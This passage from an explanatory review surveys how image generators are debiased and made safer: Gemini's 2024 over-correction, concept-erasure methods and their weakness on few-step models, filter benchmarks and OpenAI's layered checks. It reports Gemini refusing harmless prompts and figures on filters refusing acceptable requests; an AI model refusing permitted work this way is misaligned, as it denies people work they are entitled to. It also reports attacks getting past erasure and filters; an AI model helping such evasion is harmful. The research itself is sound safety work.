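The pictures remained heavily skewed. Qwen-Image's gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.816. The benchmark has three gender categories, so if the score measures straight-line distance, an even split of men and women would still score 0.5. On that assumption, the share of pictures showing the more common gender fell from roughly 95% to 87%. The age score barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.958.

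### Over-correction in Google's Gemini

In February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. According to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), people were soon outraged by pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by apparent refusals to draw white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that on 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

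The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive. Raghavan said Google hadn't intended either result, and that users who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in a historical setting should get an accurate picture.

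Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". In his note, quoted by Michigan Public (2024), he promised better launch procedures, evaluations and red-teaming.

Raghavan doesn't specify in his account whether the tuning changed the model's weights, the prompts or both. Either method can cause this mistake, because it comes from applying one target to every prompt. Varied pictures suit "a firefighter" but not "a German soldier in 1943". A benchmark that compares images against equal shares of each group would have scored Gemini's varied soldiers above accurate ones, so a developer who relied on it could have mistaken the error for progress.

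FairPro writes instructions for each prompt, so they could in principle take the setting into account. But Park and colleagues built their benchmark from occupations, so it doesn't test whether FairPro would avoid Gemini's mistake.

### Rewording, combined attributes and fine-tuning

There is little direct evidence on whether UCE's debiasing still works when a prompt is reworded. The program's balance checks and the published results both cover the names of professions. Gandikota and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion drew men in 50% of pictures of "a person" but in 88% of pictures of "a successful person", so adding an adjective could unbalance a profession again after debiasing. Fair Diffusion has a similar gap, since its lookup table has to recognise the prompt before any steering begins.

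FairPro needs no list and was tested more broadly. It reduced skew at all four levels of detail in its benchmark, from bare job titles to long descriptions. The reductions were smaller on TIBET, a separate set of prompts, where the score fell from 0.847 to 0.821 for Qwen-Image and from 0.823 to 0.777 for SANA1.5.

Correcting bias in one attribute, such as race, can skew another, such as gender. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests, 48% of pictures of "a black person" showed men, compared with 96% for "a native american person". An edit that adds Native American doctors could therefore add mostly men. Park and colleagues found that the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. Luo and colleagues found that the share of women among pictured tennis players fell when the prompt specified a South Asian player, and they warn that debiasing by prompt risks such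 side effects.

None of the experiments described here measured the balance again after fine-tuning a debiased model, so it is unknown whether the edits last. UCE's erasure of celebrities barely weakened under fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence that debiasing would last, because a small drift in the weights can leave a celebrity unrecognisable and still move the images of doctors well away from an even split. Fine-tuning on ordinary data could also introduce a new imbalance, for example if a company uses photographs of its mostly male engineers.

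Fair Diffusion and prompt rewriting work outside the weights, so fine-tuning can't remove them, but it could change how strongly the generator responds to the same steering or wording. Friedrich and colleagues add that a user could choose to make pictures more stereotyped with the same controls.

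## Whether the results carry over to current image generators

Most of the evidence on concept erasure comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which date from 2022. Newer generators differ in ways that could affect erasure. Many use a transformer instead of a U-Net, and some make a picture in four steps or fewer. Others, including OpenAI's, run only on the developer's machines, so outside researchers can't edit or inspect their weights.

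Erasure can work on newer open-weight models, but the results vary widely. TEA made attacks on Stable Diffusion 3.5 much less successful, while STEREO and AdvUnlearn hardly erased anything from Stable Diffusion XL in Deng and colleagues' audit. Much of the evidence on hosted services comes from their developers.

### Few-step models

A few-step model is a student trained, through distillation, to produce in one to four steps roughly what a slower teacher model produces in 28 or 50. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, tested whether students are as safe as their teachers and whether erasure works equally well on both.

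The researchers used two pairs of models, each consisting of a teacher and a student distilled from it. The first pair was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its publicly available Turbo version. The second was FLUX Dev and FLUX SCFM, which the researchers distilled themselves because nobody outside the company knows which model the public few-step version, FLUX Schnell, was distilled from. They tuned each erasure method for each model, then generated five pictures from each of 1,000 prompts for sexual images. The table shows the share of pictures that NudeNet flagged at a low confidence threshold of 0.2.

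| Method | SD 3.5 Large (28 steps) | SD 3.5 Turbo (4 steps) | FLUX Dev (50 steps) | FLUX SCFM (4 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |
| DICE | not tested | 3.2% | not tested | 5.3% |

The students produced more nudity than their teachers both before and after erasure. Ziv and Sharif conclude that existing methods are markedly less effective on few-step models, but part of the gap comes from the students' higher starting rates. ESD removed 66% of the flagged pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 53% from Turbo, while in the FLUX pair it removed 78% and 74%, respectively. UCE removed slightly more from Turbo (30%) than from its teacher (24%). EraseAnything, a recent method designed for models that predict a velocity, failed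 most clearly, removing 39% from the teacher and only 7% from Turbo.

Ziv and Sharif also tried erasing the concept from the teacher before distillation. Separately, they trained a LoRA adapter on the teacher and attached it to the student. Neither made the student as safe as the erased teacher, but transferring the adapter came closest.

To find out why erasure fails, they first checked whether speeding up a model directly undoes the erasure. It doesn't seem to, because the weight changes for the two goals are almost perpendicular. A more likely cause is the way distillation handles guidance. Many students learn to imitate the teacher's guided prediction in a single pass. Let $v$ be the student's predicted velocity, $v^*$ the teacher's and $\alpha$ the guidance scale. Leaving out the timestep, the student learns

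$$v(z,c) \approx v^*(z) + \alpha\left[v^*(z,c) - v^*(z)\right],$$

where $v(z,c)$ is the prediction with the concept's name and $v(z)$ the prediction without a prompt. ESD steers away from the difference between these two predictions. If distillation left the prediction without a prompt unchanged, so that $v(z) = v^*(z)$, the difference would be

$$v(z,c) - v(z) \approx \alpha\left[v^*(z,c) - v^*(z)\right].$$

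The student's direction would then be longer than the teacher's but point the same way. In Turbo, the direction was 1.2 to 3.9 times as long as the teacher's and pointed a different way, with a cosine similarity of only 0.30. Ziv and Sharif explain that distillation doesn't directly train the prediction made without a prompt, so that prediction can drift as the shared weights change. The distortion was much milder in FLUX SCFM, with a cosine similarity of 0.64.

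This explanation fits the results for ESD, which lost effectiveness on Turbo but hardly any on FLUX SCFM, and for UCE, which doesn't use this direction. It fits EraseAnything less well, since that method also became weaker on FLUX SCFM. Turbo was about twice as sensitive as its teacher to small changes in its weights, which may also explain why edits go wrong. Ziv and Sharif don't claim to have established the full cause.

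Their own method, DICE (Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure), keeps ESD's loss but changes the rest of the training.

1. The frozen few-step model makes a finished picture of the concept.
2. The program adds a random amount of noise, with every level equally likely. ESD's usual procedure would mostly use very noisy pictures from a few-step model, and the direction is most distorted in those.
3. The trained copy learns from the ESD loss and two further terms. One reduces attention to the concept's words, and the other keeps the copy's predictions close to the frozen model's.

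DICE had the lowest NudeNet rates on all three few-step models, including 4.6% on FLUX Schnell, where no other method got below 16%. UnlearnDiffAtk still got around DICE 27% of the time on Turbo and 50% on FLUX SCFM.

The low rates also depend on the detector. Stable Diffusion's safety filter flagged 43.1% of the pictures that Turbo made after DICE, while NudeNet flagged 3.2%. Some of the difference may come from suggestive pictures without exposed body parts. The two detectors mostly rank the methods in the same order, but they give different estimates of how much sexual content remains. Ziv and Sharif didn't test AdvUnlearn or STEREO, so it is unknown whether methods designed to resist attacks work on few-step models.

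Users can also run an ordinary model with fewer steps to save time. Reducing FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16 raised its NudeNet rate from 25.6% to 28.1%. After erasure with EraseAnything, the same reduction raised the rate from 8.2% to 10.0%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, going from 28 steps to 16 raised the rate by less than one percentage point.

### More kinds of harm

A public generator has to deal with more than nudity. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, compiled 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, including bloody scenes, drug crime, company logos and political figures. They made two pictures from each prompt and counted the prompt as risky if either picture showed the intended harm. A vision-language model classified the pictures using a written description of what to look for in each case, with 91.8% accuracy.

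Without any defence, Stable Diffusion 3 produced risky pictures for 92.3% of prompts, averaged over the categories, compared with 79.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be riskier. But they kept only prompts that produced the intended harm in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, which makes those two models look worse than the others. The trend also doesn't hold for every harm. For explicit pornography, the rate was 97.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 83.4% for version 3 and 20.8% for PixArt, whose developers seem to have suppressed such content.

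The researchers tested defences only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their results show how well protection extends to other harms but not whether it extends to newer models. The table gives the share of risky prompts for some of the nine methods. TRCE is a 2025 erasure method that edits both the text and image sides of the model. The CLIP scores are multiplied by 100 and come from the models protected against the first four kinds of harm.

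| Method | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing | Illegal acts | Copyright | Political | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% | 82.6% | 91.4% | 31.0 |
| SLD | 87.4% | 17.9% | 39.1% | 32.2% | 64.6% | 64.4% | 30.0 |
| UCE | 61.8% | 37.5% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 54.5% | 23.9% | 29.7 |
| RECE | 39.9% | 20.0% | 51.3% | 29.4% | training failed | training failed | 28.4 |
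| MACE | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 28.1% | 0.5% | 25.1 |
| TRCE | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 30.5 |

No method worked well in every respect. MACE came closest, but it made pictures match their prompts much less well. TRCE almost eliminated pornography and preserved quality, but 40% of the prompts for illegal acts still produced images of them. A category such as illegal acts covers many scenes that look nothing alike, so there is no single visual concept to erase.

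Filters did better in this test. A keyword list reduced the average rate from 79.0% to 11.9%, and a text classifier reduced it to 17.0%. Two image classifiers reduced it to 51.0% and 66.2%. All four together reduced it to 8.9%.

The test behind these figures favoured the text filters, because GPT-4o had rewritten the prompts to make the intended harm clear and the researchers wrote the keyword list for the benchmark's own categories. The harmless-looking prompts that ART found would be much harder to catch this way. The results also don't include how many harmless requests each filter blocked. When the researchers used attacks to reword the prompts, some got past every type of filter, including the combination.

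### One unsafe direction or many

Some safeguards treat everything unsafe as one region of the text encoder's embedding space. SAFREE, for example, moves every prompt away from a fixed "toxic" subspace. Friedrich and colleagues found that removing a single unsafe direction didn't make their generator safer. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) later investigated why such a safeguard might fail.

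The study used 30 unsafe phrases and 30 harmless counterparts for each of seven categories, such as violence, self-harm and hate. The unsafe categories had about as little in common as unrelated harmless topics did. A subspace built from six categories covered the seventh poorly. Describing one category took about 22 directions, and describing all seven together took about 187.

Removing that many directions also distorts harmless requests, though removing fewer misses some harms. A classifier trained to separate unsafe phrases from ordinary ones caught 94.5% of new unsafe phrases. It also wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary harmless phrases and 27.0% of phrases about subjects such as combat sports, medical emergencies and historical conflicts.

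CALM, the researchers' alternative, compares each prompt with pairs of unsafe and harmless phrases. It selects up to three categories in which the prompt is closer to the unsafe side, and leaves the prompt alone if there are none. If one category applies, the correction to a token's embedding $h$ is

$$h' = \begin{cases} h - (q\cdot h + m)\,q & \text{if } q\cdot h + m > 0,\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

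The unit vector $q$ points from the harmless phrases towards the unsafe ones, and $m$ is a small safety margin. The formula moves an unsafe token just far enough to reach the harmless side. CALM makes a similar correction to the guidance during the first 30% of denoising.

The next table shows how often the Ring-A-Bell prompts produced nudity.

| Model | No safeguard | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
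| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7% | 27.8% | 7.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 69.6% | 30.4% | 24.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4% | 72.2% | 43.0% |
| SANA1.5 | 39.2% | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0% | 32.9% | 19.0% |

SAFREE worked well on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but hardly at all on FLUX.1. CALM removed about 90% of the successful attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 41% to 69% on the newer models, and it lowered the CLIP score on FLUX.1 from 0.311 to 0.286. The FLUX.1 results are the strongest evidence that results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 can be misleading. The reported rates are consistent with a test set of only 79 prompts, in which case CALM's lead over SAFREE on Stable Diffusion XL is five prompts. As with SLD, anyone who controls the program can switch CALM off.

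### What developers use

OpenAI's image models have moved further from the designs that erasure researchers study. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an autoregressive image generator, which builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. ESD's formulas rely on noise predictions, so they don't apply to such a model without changes.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists several safeguards, but concept erasure isn't among them.

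1. OpenAI filters harmful and sensitive content out of the training data.
2. A language model checks each request and refuses those that break the rules.
3. A second model, which can reason about text and images, checks the prompt and any uploaded pictures. It also looks at the two together to spot harmful edits.
4. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

The main layers are the same as in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card from April 2026. OpenAI tested the newer system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. These are the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the system's two models.

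| Prompts | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The system relied almost entirely on blocking requests or pictures to protect users from sexual content, so the test can't show what the model would have drawn without those checks. OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the rates don't reflect ordinary use. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026), OpenAI reports that people make about 4 billion images a week with its tools, so even one unsafe picture in a million would mean 4,000 a week.

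Stricter checks also block more harmless requests. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the system with only prompt and output blocking produced forbidden content in 4.5% of cases and refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Adding refusals by the chat model lowered the rate of forbidden content to 2.9% but raised the refusal rate for acceptable requests to 14.4%.

Filters offer less protection when a company releases its model's weights, as Black Forest Labs does with some FLUX models. Black Forest Labs (2026) says it filters known child sexual abuse material and several categories of nude and pornographic material out of its training data. It adds other safeguards before and after release and acknowledges that there are "no silver bullets". The company's *FLUX.2 dev* card describes the same filtering for FLUX.2. The erasure tests above used the first generation of FLUX, so they don't show how well this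 filtering works. The company put a newer model, FLUX 3, on the EU market in July 2026.

### Pictures that look harmless

A picture can also be dangerous because of how people use it. A forged record may contain nothing shocking, and a cheerful cartoon can give unsafe medical advice. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this functional visual harm. They wrote 669 requests for such pictures, covering instructions for harmful acts, false evidence, fake interfaces, false authority and harmful persuasion.

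The 11 tested generators refused an average of 2.45% of the requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%. Three language models rated how fully the pictures achieved the harmful purpose, giving an average of 4.46 out of 5. Their ratings closely matched human ratings on 300 pictures. GPT Image 2 also had the highest harm rating, 4.93, probably because it followed the requests most accurately.

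This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for only 1.64% of its adversarial prompts, because the two tests used different prompts and definitions of harm. But a developer's test can miss harms it wasn't designed to cover.

Existing detectors missed most of these pictures. Zhu and colleagues tested five detectors on 500 harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones of the same kinds, such as ordinary diagrams and records. Given only the picture, the detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% with a general safety policy and 90.8% when it checked separately for each of the five harmful uses. It raised no false alarms in either case, though with only 200 harmless pictures the true rate could be above 1%. The separate checks had an advantage because the researchers built them around the same five uses as the benchmark.

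Concept erasure is poorly suited to preventing forgery. A forged receipt, for example, looks like a real one, so a model that could no longer draw forged receipts would probably be unable to draw receipts at all.

### Misuse through an ordinary interface

A deliberate attacker doesn't need technical skill. In early 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised edits of photographs of real people. They could request these in ordinary words, without adversarial prompts or access to the model's weights.

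Attack success rates are a poor guide to this kind of misuse, which depends on whether a service accepts the request. Erasing nudity would only partly help, because an edit can sexualise someone without showing them nude. A filter that checks only the finished picture can't detect whether the person agreed to it. A service has more information if it checks the photograph and the request together, as OpenAI says it does.

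The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments to the EU's AI Act had entered into force. The amendments ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent, and these bans apply from 2 December 2026.
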